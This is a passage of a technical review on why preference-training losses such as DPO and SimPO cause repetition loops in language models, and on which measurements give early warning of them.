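Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, come closer to predicting a loop. They first prove that the DPO loss hardly restricts where probability goes. Suppose no response appears in more than one pair, and the model can set each response's probability separately. The loss then approaches its minimum as the rejected responses approach zero probability, provided the chosen ones stay above zero. Each chosen response could have a probability of one in a billion, with nearly all the remaining probability on text outside the training data. Changing β can slow the move toward such a solution but can't rule it out.

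*Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports this kind of shift in practice, towards "out-of-distribution" responses. But that term covers anything outside the training pairs, from a good paraphrase to nonsense.

To find out which text might gain probability, Fisch and colleagues analyse a bag-of-words model, which gives each token one score and ignores order and context. When the two responses are equally long, a DPO step changes each token's score in proportion to its count in the chosen response minus its count in the rejected one.

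In a simple example with a vocabulary of four words, the chosen response is "the cat sat" and the rejected one is "the cat ran". "The" and "cat" occur equally often in both, so training changes only the scores of "sat" and "ran". The table shows the probabilities of three possible texts as training continues.

| Change in score ("sat", "ran") | "the cat sat" | "the cat ran" | "sat sat sat" |
|---|---|---|---|
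| 0, 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| +1, −1 | 2.1% | 0.28% | 15% |
| +2, −2 | 0.86% | 0.016% | 47% |
| +4, −4 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 90% |

The chosen sentence gains probability at first, but "sat sat sat" then overtakes it. Fisch and colleagues prove that the probability of a text made only of the most separating token never falls relative to that of the chosen response. They also prove that an upper bound on the chosen response's probability falls during training, although the probability itself can rise for a while, as it does here. With β at 0.1, the margin in the last row is still only 0.8, so DPO would keep increasing it.

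The bag-of-words example can't show whether DPO makes transformers loop, even though the last column resembles the "when when when" summary. A bag-of-words model can't make "sat" likely as the third word without making it likely in every position, whereas a transformer can raise the probability of "sat" after "the cat" and leave it low after another "sat". The bag-of-words model also writes texts of a fixed length, so it has no end token whose probability could fall.

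A shared shift in the hidden state would make a transformer behave more like a bag-of-words model, because it changes the logits by the same amounts at every position. But the two accounts predict different winning tokens. In the bag-of-words model, the winning token must occur more often in the chosen response than in the rejected one. In Li and colleagues' adapter runs on driving data, most of the tokens that took over never appeared in the training text, so differences in word counts can't explain why they won. Most of these tokens' rows in $W$ were among the longest 1%, and a shift in the direction of a token's row raises its logit more when the row is longer. The models that cycled through forms of "crash" or "collision" may be closer to the bag-of-words pattern, since such words probably occur in text about driving.

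### Favourites, rare tokens and the choice of loss

*Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that when the chosen response loses probability, most of the lost probability goes to the model's most likely output. If Razin and colleagues' formula is right, this can't be a general rule, because a likely token gains only if its row points in a suitable direction. Jian and colleagues tested their idea on one question, "11 × 12 = ?", with five correct and five incorrect answers sampled from a small Qwen model. They left the model's most likely answer out of the pairs, and DPO still raised its probability. But DPO also raised the probability of the correct answers, and the researchers tracked no other answer from outside the pairs.

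Li and colleagues offer a better comparison because they trained the same base model on the same UltraFeedback pairs with several losses. At each position in a set of rejected responses, they measured how much of the released probability went to the ten tokens that the starting model had ranked highest there. The table also gives the share that went to the one token that gained the most across all positions. A budget of 1 means three passes over the data, and degenerate answers are repetitive or nearly empty.

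| Loss and starting model | Budget | To the ten likeliest tokens | To the biggest gainer | Degenerate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Llama-2-7B | 1 | 77% | 4% | 3% |
| SimPO, Llama-2-7B | 1 | 4% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| SimPO on all weights, Llama-2-7B | 3 | 5% | 27% | 80% |
| Per-token ranking, Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2% | 97% | 99% |
| SimPO, Llama-3-8B after SFT | 1 | 67% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| SimPO, Llama-3-8B after SFT | 3 | 46% | 2.7% | 0% |

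Likely tokens gained the most probability under DPO, while a single unlikely token gained the most under the per-token ranking loss used in the main *ECHO* runs. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because they may describe different losses.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each loss keeps pushing the two responses apart. With β at 0.1, DPO's push almost vanishes once the gap has widened by 50 nats in total, or about 0.3 nats per token in a response of average length. SimPO pushes until the gap is about 2.4 nats per token, and the per-token ranking loss until it is about 42. The favourite's median lead over the eventual well token was 17.5 nats, so only the ranking loss kept pushing until the gap was larger than that lead. Even so, SimPO also lifted one token past the favourite at many positions when Li and colleagues trained all the weights for three times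 as long.

The 77% figure for DPO is weaker evidence for squeezing than it looks. If a rejected token lost probability and all the others stayed in the same proportions to one another, most of the gain would still go to likely tokens. In the earlier four-token example, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.13 and 0.02, removing D and rescaling the rest would give A 61% of D's probability. Under squeezing, B and C would also lose probability to A. A combined share for the ten most likely tokens can't show whether the top token gained probability from the others.

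A shift to rare tokens does not always cause a loop. In the shorter SimPO run from Llama-2, the lost probability spread thinly across many rare tokens, and the answers became strings of unrelated words. Few of these answers counted as degenerate, but a reward model scored the untrained model's answer higher on 93% of prompts.

The starting model and the length of training may matter as much as the loss. SimPO moved most of the lost probability to likely tokens when it started from an SFT model, but that run also used a different base model and slightly different settings. Tripling the length of training lowered the share that went to likely tokens from 67% to 46%.

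The accounts also rest on measurements at different positions. Ren and Sutherland measured how concentrated probability was along chosen responses, Li and colleagues tracked the released probability along rejected ones, and Razin and colleagues looked only at the first token of an answer. Training lowers the probability of tokens in rejected responses, so probability may move differently there than in chosen ones. It may move differently again in text the model writes itself.

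Squeezing alone could hardly create a well. A token 17 nats behind the most likely token gains almost nothing from a squeezing step, and the gap widens. Consistent with this, Mouiche and Bahi found that text that was already improbable lost a disproportionate amount of probability during DPO. For a rare token to become the most likely one, the hidden state has to move a long way towards that token's row.

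### A parallel in reinforcement learning

The squeezing argument also applies to reinforcement learning, where *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* derives what happens to the other tokens when training penalises one. If a small step of size $s$ pushes down token $r$, the probability of any other token $i$ changes by

$$\Delta p_i \approx s\,p_i\,(p_r + p_i - Q), \qquad Q = \sum_j p_j^2$$

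Another token therefore gains probability only if its probability and the rejected token's add up to more than $Q$. In the four-token example, $Q$ is 0.44. When training rejects D, A gains because the sum is 0.62, while B and C lose because their sums are 0.27 and 0.15. When training rejects A, all the others gain because A's probability alone exceeds $Q$.

The analysis also predicts the change in entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. Pushing down a token whose probability is below $Q$ lowers entropy, while pushing down one above $Q$ tends to raise it. In the example, entropy starts at 1.00 nats. One step of size 1 lowers it to 0.82 if D is the rejected token and raises it to 1.11 if A is.

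To test this, the researchers trained SmolLM3-3B on mathematics problems using only one kind of update at a time. When they penalised only unlikely tokens, scores often improved early on, but the model eventually collapsed into confident text that was repetitive or generic. When they penalised only likely tokens, the text became increasingly random. These results link penalising unlikely tokens to repetition more directly than Ren and Sutherland's experiments do.

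The formula applies to any softmax, so it also describes how DPO pushes down a rejected token if nothing else changes. But like Ren and Sutherland's proof, it leaves out the push on the chosen response and any changes in the hidden state.

The training data also differ. *STARE* (2026) points out that when a model samples its own answers, unlikely tokens make up a minority of the updates. This supports Ren and Sutherland's expectation that squeezing is stronger with off-policy pairs. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that extends the squeezing analysis to reinforcement learning, notes that such training also uses fresh answers at every iteration. Once a token becomes very unlikely, the model seldom samples it, so training seldom penalises it again. DPO, by contrast, penalises the same rejected response on every pass through the data, though with less weight as the margin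 grows.

Lower entropy isn't always harmful. According to *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026), penalties at positions where the model is uncertain can usefully move probability away from wrong tokens.

### Following the tokens that gain

To decide between these accounts, researchers need to record which tokens gain probability at each checkpoint, and what rank and probability those tokens had before training. They should measure this in chosen responses, rejected responses and text the model wrote itself. Sampling answers from the same checkpoints would then show whether the loops consist of the tokens that gained probability.

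Each account predicts a different pattern:

- **Squeezing:** the top-ranked token at each position gains more than its proportional share, and most of its rivals lose.
- **A shared shift:** the same token gains at nearly every position, even where it started far down the ranking.
- **The bag-of-words result:** the gaining tokens occur more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones.
- **Razin and colleagues' formula:** in one-token answers, gains in log-probability follow $w_z \cdot (w_+ - w_-)$, whatever the token's starting rank.

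Li and colleagues have done much of this for their ranking loss, but their DPO runs rarely produced degenerate text, so they can't show where the probability goes when DPO does cause a loop. The therapy model that Lai and colleagues trained would be a better subject. It repeated "What type of machine is it?", an ordinary question that suited the conversation, which suggests that the probability had not gone to a rare token. The "when when when" summary is harder to interpret because the original model may have ranked "when" low at that point, even though it is a common word. A shared shift can also raise the probability of an ordinary token, as it did with "Conf" in Llama-2.

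## How often does preference training cause loops?

DPO seems to cause loops only rarely with its usual settings and long answers. Loops can become more common with other losses, longer training and perhaps shorter answers. The relevant evidence comes from preference training aimed at something else, such as more helpful answers, because training that deliberately rejects looping answers can't show how often loops arise by accident.

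### Rates under different losses

The UltraFeedback runs by Li and colleagues give the broadest comparison. Each trained model answered 300 new prompts at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95, with a limit of 256 tokens. The table gives the share of degenerate answers after three and nine passes over the data. The last column shows how often a reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the starting model's.

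| Loss and starting model | Degenerate, 3 passes | Degenerate, 9 passes | Preferred to starting model (3, 9 passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Llama-2-7B | 3% | 1% | 68%, 66% |
| SimPO, Llama-2-7B | 0.7% | 28% | 7%, 6% |
| SimPO on all weights, Llama-2-7B | 0.7% | 80% | 10%, 7% |
| SimPO on all weights, Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 86% | 13%, 3% |
| SimPO on all weights, Llama-3-8B after SFT | 1.3% | 0% | 63%, 34% |
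| Per-token ranking, Llama-2-7B | 99% | not run | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference model, Llama-2-7B | 99% | 99% | 26%, 17% |

DPO's rate fell from 3% to 1% with longer training, but that is a drop from nine answers to three, which is too small to suggest that the extra training helped. SimPO's rate depends heavily on the starting model and the amount of training. After three passes, it was below 1% for Llama-2 but 30% for Llama-3.1. After nine passes that updated all the weights, most answers from both models were degenerate.

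SimPO didn't cause loops when it started from an SFT model, but SFT may not be the only reason. That run followed the recipe of Meng and colleagues, with batches four times as large and a learning rate 40% lower than in the runs that started from base models. Over nine passes, the base models therefore received about four times as many updates. These differences may matter because the start of a collapse in Llama-2 tracked the sum of the learning rates.

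That model still got worse without looping. Li and colleagues found that its answers became less predictable to the SFT model it had started from. Their average log-probability per token fell from −1.35 after three passes to −3.86 after nine, which lowers a typical token's probability from about 26% to 2%. Over the same period, the model's win rate under the reward model fell from 63% of prompts to 34%, though none of the later answers counted as degenerate.

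After three passes of SimPO, Llama-2 wrote strings of unrelated words. This was similar damage, and the shared shift in the hidden state doesn't explain it. When Li and colleagues added only the shift from the SimPO run to the original model, its answers stayed about as predictable as before, and the few that failed were ordinary loops.

### How far each loss keeps pushing

Li and colleagues explain the different rates by a loss's demand, the gap per token at which it nearly stops pushing the two responses apart. They place that point at a margin of 5, where the push is about 1% as strong as at a margin of zero. Dividing by the constants in each loss gives the demand in nats per token:

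$$d_{\text{ranking}} \approx \frac{5}{\beta}, \qquad d_{\text{SimPO}} \approx \frac{5+\gamma}{\beta}, \qquad d_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{5}{\beta\,|y|}$$

The formulas give stopping points of about 42 for the per-token ranking loss (β = 0.12), 2.4 for SimPO (β = 2.5, γ = 1) and 0.3 for DPO (β = 0.1). DPO's stopping point also depends on the response length $|y|$, which averaged 182 tokens in UltraFeedback.

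Adding a reference model to the ranking loss still left 99% of answers degenerate, so the reference model isn't what protects DPO. Demand explains the result better. Among the losses that average over tokens, a single token received more than 95% of the released probability once the demand exceeded 17.5 nats, which was the median lead of the originally most likely token.

But low demand doesn't reliably limit the damage. SimPO's demand is far below 17.5, yet nine training passes that updated all the weights still made 80% of Llama-2's answers degenerate. Demand describes the gap between the two responses, and the probabilities of both can fall a long way while that gap stays small.

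Demand also predicts loops poorly under greedy decoding. Li and colleagues trained Llama-2 with DPO at values of β as low as 0.0003, where the formula gives a demand of about 92 nats per token, more than twice that of the ranking loss. None of the DPO models repeated themselves on more than 37% of prompts, and the untrained model did so on 27%. But every model trained on per-token averages repeated itself on at least 78% of prompts, including one with a β of 10 and a demand of only 0.5.

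Whether a loss sums or averages log-probabilities seems to matter in its own right. Li and colleagues describe summing and averaging as roughly equivalent once β is adjusted for length, but that description must be incomplete if DPO with a demand of 92 causes fewer loops than an averaged loss with a demand of 0.5.

### Why did DPO loop on short answers?

The therapy models that Lai and colleagues trained seem to contradict these results, because DPO made them much more repetitive and SimPO did not. Of the eight preference methods they tested on the same pairs, only DPO and OTPO clearly increased repetition above the SFT model's 0.98% of 4-grams, so preference training in general wasn't the problem. For example, the rate was 0.26% with CPO, which adds an NLL term, and 0.87% with SPPO, which uses self-play.

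Answer length might explain part of the disagreement. With β at 0.1, DPO requires a change of about 0.27 nats per token when answers are 182 tokens long, and about 5 nats per token when they are 10 tokens long. Lai and colleagues used a β of 0.08, and their SFT model's answers averaged 9.5 tokens, so the required change was about 6 nats per token, more than 20 times as high as in the UltraFeedback runs. Neither group makes this calculation, and the link between short answers and repetition is still a hypothesis.

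A demand of 6 would fit the repetition that appeared. It is too small to bring a token from 17 nats behind to the top, and the therapy model repeated an ordinary question, not a rare token. But it could overcome a small lead. An end token with a probability of 0.8 is only 1.4 nats ahead of a single rival at 0.2.

The formula gives an average, though, and training may not spread the gap evenly across tokens. In a 182-token answer, a few tokens could still account for much of DPO's total gap of about 50 nats.

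SimPO's result is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. At the same β of 0.08, SimPO's demand would be more than 62 nats per token, about ten times DPO's. If demand determined which models looped, SimPO should have done worse.

The training may have been too short for SimPO's high demand to matter, but that can't explain why DPO did worse, since DPO caused repetition in the same number of steps. With 912 pairs, three passes and a batch size of 32, training lasted only about 86 steps. Li and colleagues used the same batch size, learning rate and adapter rank for their main Llama-2 run, which lasted 504 steps. SimPO also taught the therapy model the intended behaviour less well than DPO did, which suggests that it changed the model less.

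The token-weighting variants of DPO are further evidence against a simple link between demand and repetition. They all used the same β and the same short training pairs, so their demands should have been similar, yet their repetition rates varied widely with the weight on shared tokens. High demand may make repetition possible in short answers, but which tokens training pushes matters at least as much.

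One could test the hypothesis by training on the same therapy pairs with a β of about 1.8, which would lower DPO's demand to the level of the UltraFeedback runs. If the model learned the preference just as well but stopped repeating itself, demand would be a good explanation for the repetition. A SimPO run with a β of 2.5 would show whether SimPO's good result depended on its unusual β.

### Repeated rounds of DPO

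Developers often run preference training several times, using fresh answers from the latest model. If they also make that model the new reference, every log-ratio resets to zero and DPO pushes at full strength again. Several rounds could therefore open a much wider gap than a single round, even with the same β.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied whether repeated training exaggerates a model's traits. They first used 100 preference pairs to give Qwen3-4B-Instruct a trait such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone. Further rounds used 40 to 160 pairs, with chosen answers from the latest model and rejected answers from the original. The trait often grew stronger from round to round, and the style became more repetitive. By the fourth round, the mystical model's average sentence length had fallen sharply, and its answers had become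 strings of short, similar sentences such as "You're not broken. You're not failing." This wasn't a repetition loop, because the words kept changing.

Three runs deteriorated further, and their answers stopped making sense. Roe and colleagues tracked the branching factor, an estimate of how many plausible next tokens the model has at each step. It usually rose as the optimism grew stronger, but it fell sharply in these three runs. Those runs combined 120 or 160 pairs per round with a β of 0.025 or 0.05, the lowest values tested. A lower β means a higher demand, so the formula roughly predicts this. A loop would lower the branching factor, because each repeated token is almost certain, but so would any other loss of variety.

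Restarting from the original model in each round mostly stopped the traits from growing. Raising the learning rate in this setup mainly made the models incoherent. The accumulated changes to the weights therefore seem to matter more than the repeated use of model-written data. These results cover style and coherence and don't show how often models loop.

Imitation led to more obvious repetition in one case. Roe and colleagues used SFT to train successive models on their predecessors' answers, and a model with the optimistic trait ended up writing little except repeated good-luck emojis. Its first version learned from 24 examples and each later version from 40. None of the training data included rejected answers.

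### Loops that appear before preference training

A finished model has usually been through SFT as well, so someone who compares it only with the original model can blame the wrong stage for its loops. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) measured loops after each stage in models that transcribe scanned documents. It tested the models on 496 pages, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese, and counted an output as looping if it reached the token limit and contained repeated text.

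| Model | Original | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.41% | 1.01% | 0.40% |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 2.62% | 1.61% | 0.20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.42% | 1.61% | 1.01% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.60% | 3.23% | 1.41% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.96% | 16.13% | 4.03% |

DPO reduced looping in all five models, but Cardoso and colleagues had deliberately used looping transcriptions as rejected responses. The results show that DPO doesn't always cause loops, but not how often it does when the training data has nothing to do with repetition.

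The smaller Qwen model looped on 3 pages originally, 16 after SFT and 7 after DPO. DPO cut the count by more than half, but someone who compared only the first and last versions might blame it for the increase, since the count more than doubled overall. The counts are small, but the rise after SFT is too large to dismiss as noise.

The way SFT updates the model can matter too. When Cardoso and colleagues trained an adapter for Gemma, looping rose from 34% to 52%, whereas training all the model's weights had halved it. The adapter run also used a higher learning rate and an extra pass over the data, so the adapter may not be the cause.

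*DeLoop* (2026) reports a similar effect in agents that get stuck repeating actions rather than tokens. A Qwen3-8B agent looped in 6.5% of tasks after DPO. Further SFT on successful solutions, which should have been harmless, raised this to 29.7%, and another round of DPO cut it to 2.3%. The DPO data was again designed to discourage loops.

Looking inside the model may not show which training stage caused the repetition. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 models from four families and identified small sets of internal units whose activity distinguishes repetitive from ordinary text. They then tracked this activity through further training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) substantially changed the pattern of activity associated with repetition. Reward-based training mostly kept the pattern but changed how often it occurred or how strongly it affected the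 output.

If the same is true of DPO, a loop that appears after preference training could use the same internal mechanisms as the loops the model was already prone to. Finding those mechanisms active would then do little to explain why the model had started to loop.

### Can repetition identify the cause?

The repeated text sometimes helps identify the cause of the repetition. If a model fills its answers with a token it almost never used before, such as "textt", an ordinary loop is an unlikely explanation. SFT is also a less likely cause, since SFT alone formed no well in Llama-2. A loop made of an ordinary phrase is much less informative, because it could come from SFT or several other causes.

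**Decoding settings.** The untrained Llama-2 repeated itself on 27% of prompts under greedy decoding, so a switch from sampling to greedy decoding could look like damage from training. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) describes three kinds of repetition in a deployed system. A presence penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens already used, helped with only one of them. Even when a penalty reduces repetition, that doesn't prove decoding was the cause, because the penalty could be hiding a tendency that came from training.

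**Distillation.** A student model can loop far more than its teacher without any preference training, as Pipis and colleagues found.

A mistake in the software that serves the model could look much like the end-token mismatch that Yang and colleagues found in distillation. If the software checks for the wrong end token, it will continue generating text after the model has output its own end token. Wrong markers in the chat template, which separates the user's text from the model's, can also put the model in a context that never appeared in its training.

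**Output length.** A longer limit gives a model more chances to fall into a loop. Suppose an answer has a 1% chance of entering a permanent loop in every 100 tokens and otherwise continues to the limit. About 2.5% of answers would be looping by 256 tokens, the limit Li and colleagues used, and 56% by 8,192 tokens. The low rates they found for DPO may therefore not include loops that start later in long answers.

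Preference training can cause loops. When Li and colleagues trained the same model on the same pairs for the same number of passes, 3% of its answers were degenerate with DPO and 99% with the per-token ranking loss. Finding the cause of loops in a finished model requires comparing saved versions from before and after each training stage, on the same prompts and with the same template, decoding settings and output limit. If loops first appear after the preference stage, that stage is the likely cause. Training the same SFT model to imitate only the chosen responses, for the same number of steps, would show whether the rejected responses were responsible or whether any further training would have had the same effect.

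## Which measurements give warning?

Comparing saved versions of a model shows which training stage made it loop, but only after the looping has begun. A measurement made before or during training could give developers time to stop or change the run. Developers usually track the loss, the margin and the accuracy on held-out pairs, but none of these predicts looping.

### Loss, margin and ranking accuracy

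The loss and the margin can both improve while chosen and rejected responses lose probability together. Ranking accuracy stops changing too early to give warning. In the driving runs of Li and colleagues, accuracy on held-out pairs levelled off at 93% to 97% within 300 to 500 steps, both in runs that later collapsed and in runs with protection against collapse. The margin then grew to three or four times its value at that point.

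A limit on the margin wouldn't work either, because models differ too much. In long runs, a single token began to absorb the lost probability at a margin of 13 to 27 nats in OLMo-3 and 44 to 59 nats in OLMo-2. A limit of 40 nats would come too late for OLMo-3, and a limit of 13 nats would stop OLMo-2's training long before this began.

On UltraFeedback, models that ranked answers more accurately tended to write worse ones. Li and colleagues measured how accurately 17 Llama-2 runs ranked held-out pairs of answers, and how often a public reward model scored each run's own answers above the starting model's on 300 prompts. The rank correlation between accuracy and this win rate was −0.78, or −0.79 with a second reward model. The most accurate run, which trained all the weights with SimPO for nine passes over the data, ranked 76% of pairs correctly but won on only 7% of prompts, while a DPO run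 with 63% accuracy won on 68%.

The 17 runs are not independent, since many share a loss and differ only in a setting or in length. The correlation therefore mostly reflects differences between losses, and it doesn't prove that raising one model's accuracy makes its answers worse. It also concerns general answer quality, and similar accuracy can accompany very different rates of degeneration. After three passes, the per-token ranking loss reached 68% accuracy and SimPO 67%, yet 99% of answers were degenerate with the ranking loss and 0.7% with SimPO.

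### The chosen response's probability

Tracking the chosen response's log-probability can reveal a fall that the margin hides when both responses become less likely, but a higher value isn't always better. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters using DPO and two related losses, and had a reward model compare their answers with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo. The best results often came at middling log-probabilities. Models that gave the chosen responses somewhat less probability wrote more varied answers but recalled facts less well.

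How far the chosen responses' log-probability falls is also a poor guide to looping. In the driving runs, this log-probability fell by 14.3 nats per token in Llama-3.1-8B, where 18% of answers were degenerate, but by only 3.9 in Qwen2.5-14B, where 80% of answers were degenerate. In Gemma-2-9B, the chosen responses became slightly more likely, but the model still cycled through forms of "crash". A large fall is a good reason to sample some answers, but sampling is still worthwhile when the fall is small.

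### Entropy and the most likely tokens

Shi and colleagues propose two other warning signs, both based on the ten most likely next tokens. One is a fall in their entropy, which means the model has begun to favour a few of the ten. Under DPO, entropy rose as answers became more varied, then fell, and answer quality often peaked at the turning point. The other is a fall in the ten tokens' combined probability. This happened with a hinge loss, where entropy kept rising and the output became more random.

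Both measurements take little enough compute to check every 50 steps, as the researchers did. Falling entropy is the more relevant warning sign for loops, but the evidence concerns answer quality in two models from 2024, not repetition.

The second sign would not detect a vocabulary well. If one token has a probability of 95%, the current top ten hold nearly all the probability, so their combined probability looks normal. Tracking the ten tokens that the *starting* model ranked highest is more informative. Across the 17 runs of Li and colleagues, the share of released probability that went to those tokens had a correlation of +0.74 with one reward model's preference and +0.87 with the other's. However, this measure would not detect squeezing, which keeps probability among the original top tokens.

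Ren and Sutherland tracked the probability of the most likely token. This probability rises under squeezing, but it also rises in a well or when a model has learned the expected format. It is much easier to interpret when recorded with the token's identity and its rank in the starting model.

### The end token and the released probability

Measuring the end token's probability after a reference answer takes one forward pass per example and no sampling. In the therapy models of Lai and colleagues, this probability tracked answer length more closely than repetition. DPO and OTPO both lowered it, and about 10% of answers ran to 30 tokens or more under each method, but DPO produced more than twice as many repeated 4-grams as OTPO. The comparison used fully trained models, so it can't show whether the probability falls before loops appear.

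A low reading doesn't identify the cause either, because a well token whose probability rises everywhere also lowers the probability of the end token. And the reading can be normal when a well takes effect only after the answer has ended.

The share of released probability that one token takes is a more direct test for a well. In Li and colleagues' 17 base-model lineages, one token took more than half in 12 cases, and most answers were degenerate in nine of those. The other three might be early warnings rather than false alarms, but nobody knows whether longer training would have made those models loop. The measure missed Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B, where several forms of one word shared the probability. Adding up the shares of related word forms before applying the threshold should reduce such misses.

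### Scoring pairs before training

The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score can give the earliest warning, because it needs only the training pairs and the starting model. Razin and colleagues derived it from their theory of likelihood displacement. With $h^+_k$ and $h^-_k$ for the hidden states from which the model predicts token $k$ of the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

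$$\text{CHES} = \Big(\sum_k h^+_k\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_k h^-_k\Big) - \Big\|\sum_k h^+_k\Big\|^2$$

Suppose the chosen response's hidden states add up to (3, 1), so the squared length is 10. If the rejected response's states add up to (4, 2), the dot product is 14, and subtracting 10 gives a score of +4. If they add up to (1, −2), the dot product is 1 and the score is −9. The theory predicts that training on the first pair will lower the chosen response's probability more than training on the second.

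Razin and colleagues tested this by scoring every pair in a dataset, which takes a single forward pass over the data. They then picked five sets of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and ran DPO on each set separately. In all three models they tried, sets with higher scores produced larger falls in the chosen responses' log-probability, in exactly the predicted order. With the lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen responses became more likely. The edit distance between the two responses and the similarity of their last hidden states were almost useless for predicting these changes.

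The score tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer, because the hidden states of different responses nearly always have a positive dot product. In the example, a rejected response whose hidden states sum to (6, 2) scores +10, even though that sum points in the same direction as the chosen response's. An identical response would score 0. A length-normalised version reduces this bias and is better for comparing pairs of different lengths.

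All this evidence is about displacement, not loops. A high score identifies pairs likely to lower the chosen response's probability, but it doesn't predict whether the lost probability will go to a paraphrase, a harmful answer or a repeated token. The therapy pairs are worth testing further. Lai and colleagues found that making the responses less similar did not reduce DPO's repetition, but they measured similarity by edit distance, which had already failed to predict displacement.

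### Tracking the offset during training

The common-mode offset can be visible before a well forms. Li and colleagues had snapshots every 50 steps for nine collapsing lineages. In seven of them, before the well token took over, it was already among the eight tokens that the offset lifted most, in one case 1,200 steps ahead. Held-out ranking had levelled off long before the takeover and gave no warning.

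They read this signal only from completed runs, when they already knew which token to look for. Even in a healthy run, eight tokens will top the list, so a token's appearance there isn't enough to raise an alarm. A usable alarm would need a threshold for how far a token has risen, and testing on runs whose outcome was still unknown.

The offset's length is a less useful warning than its direction. The table compares the offset's length with the median dose in some of the UltraFeedback runs. The dose is the offset's lift to a token divided by the lead that lift must overcome.

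| Run | Offset length | Median dose | Degenerate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, Llama-2, 3 passes | 84 | 1.92 | 99% |
| SimPO, Llama-2, 3 passes | 114 | 0.29 | 0.7% |
| SimPO, Llama-2, 9 passes | 82 | 0.53 | 28% |
| SimPO on all weights, Llama-2, 9 passes | 85 | 1.29 | 80% |
| SimPO on all weights, Llama-3.1, 3 passes | 75 | 0.52 | 30% |
| DPO, Llama-2, 9 passes | 44 | 0.12 | 1% |

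The run with the longest offset gave almost no degenerate answers. The dose ranks the runs by degeneration much better than offset length does, but two runs with a dose near 0.5 still gave about 30% degenerate answers. A dose below one is therefore good evidence against a well but weak evidence that the output is sound. Measuring the dose requires access to the weights and a copy of the starting model, but only 80 rejected responses.

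### Checking the output

The most direct check is to sample answers and look for repetition. This detects loops well, but rarely before they begin. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 3,630 prompts from three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They marked the first token of each loop and set each alarm's threshold so that the alarm would go off in at most 5% of healthy validation answers. For looping answers that triggered an alarm, the table shows how often the first alarm came before the loop.

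| Signal | Apertus-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms at random | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Repeated n-grams | 14% | 30% | 7% |
| Low entropy | 11% | 12% | 8% |
| Probe on hidden states | 66% | 59% | 26% |

Repeated n-grams do worse than chance as an early warning because they appear only after a loop has completed its first cycle. The median alarm came 156 to 187 tokens after the loop began. Stopping generation at that point still saves most of a 4,096-token budget.

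The probe is a small classifier that De Negri and colleagues trained to recognise hidden states that occur shortly before or during a loop. It adds almost no computation, because the model produces those states anyway, but on prompts from new sources its rate of early alarms fell to 20% in Llama and 12% in Mistral. Duan and colleagues also predict sentence loops from hidden states, after calibrating their monitor on 50 loop-free answers per model. De Negri and colleagues point out, though, that the threshold was tuned to detect loops, not to give early warning. Each of these monitors warns about one answer at a time. A rising number of alarms between checkpoints could show that training is going wrong, but neither group tested that.

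The choice of loop detector matters too. Liquid AI's rule requires four repeats over at least 60 characters. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* uses a looser rule that flags either three exact repeats of 5 to 40 tokens at the end of the text or four consecutive lines with the same content. For that paper, human reviewers judged 81 outputs without seeing either detector's results and found repetition in 44.

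| Detector | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid AI | 26 | 1 | 18 |
| Looser rule | 36 | 5 | 8 |

Liquid AI's rule missed 12 lists that had collapsed into one answer repeated under different numbers, and six repeats of long blocks. The looser rule caught more lists, but four of its five false alarms came from checking lines that looked identical once the software had stripped their formatting. These error rates won't carry over to ordinary use, because the sample was chosen to include many outputs that the looser rule had flagged, and all of them came from list-making prompts. Liquid AI's stricter rule suits collecting training examples automatically, where false alarms do harm, while the looser one is useful for finding failures if someone reads what it flags.

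*LoopGuard* (2026) measures repetition across a whole text, which can help detect long repeated blocks. It looks for text that has fewer than 20% distinct tokens and compresses to about 12% of its original size. It also measures how long the top token's probability stays above 0.9, and requires the signs to persist because a short confident passage is normal.

None of these checks would detect strings of unrelated words. To detect those, Li and colleagues measure how probable the trained model's answers are under the starting model. Answers from their SimPO models had an average negative log-probability of 3.1 to 4.3 nats per token, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 1% to 5%. Ordinary loops lower this value, because language models assign high probability to repeated text. Unusually high and unusually low values are therefore both worth checking, and an average over many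 answers could hide a mixture of the two.

### Telling the explanations apart

It is best to check the output first, since anyone can do that, and to examine the model's internals only if loops have become more common.

1. Run the same prompts through the models from before and after preference training under identical settings, once with greedy decoding and once with sampling. If both models loop equally often, the built-in tendency is explanation enough. If loops increase only under sampling, squeezing is a good candidate.

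2. Find where each loop begins. If it begins after a complete answer, compare the end token's probability at reference endings in the two models. A clear drop supports the third explanation. If it begins in the middle of an answer, a missed stop can't be what started it.

3. Give the earlier model the text up to the start of the loop and see where it ranks the tokens that follow. High ranks fit a built-in loop or squeezing. If the same low-ranked token takes over in unrelated answers, a shared shift is more likely. Adding the first few repetitions to the text then tests whether training also made the loop harder to leave.

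4. Measure which tokens gained probability, and check whether the gains went to each position's original favourite, as squeezing predicts, or to one token almost everywhere, as a shared shift does.

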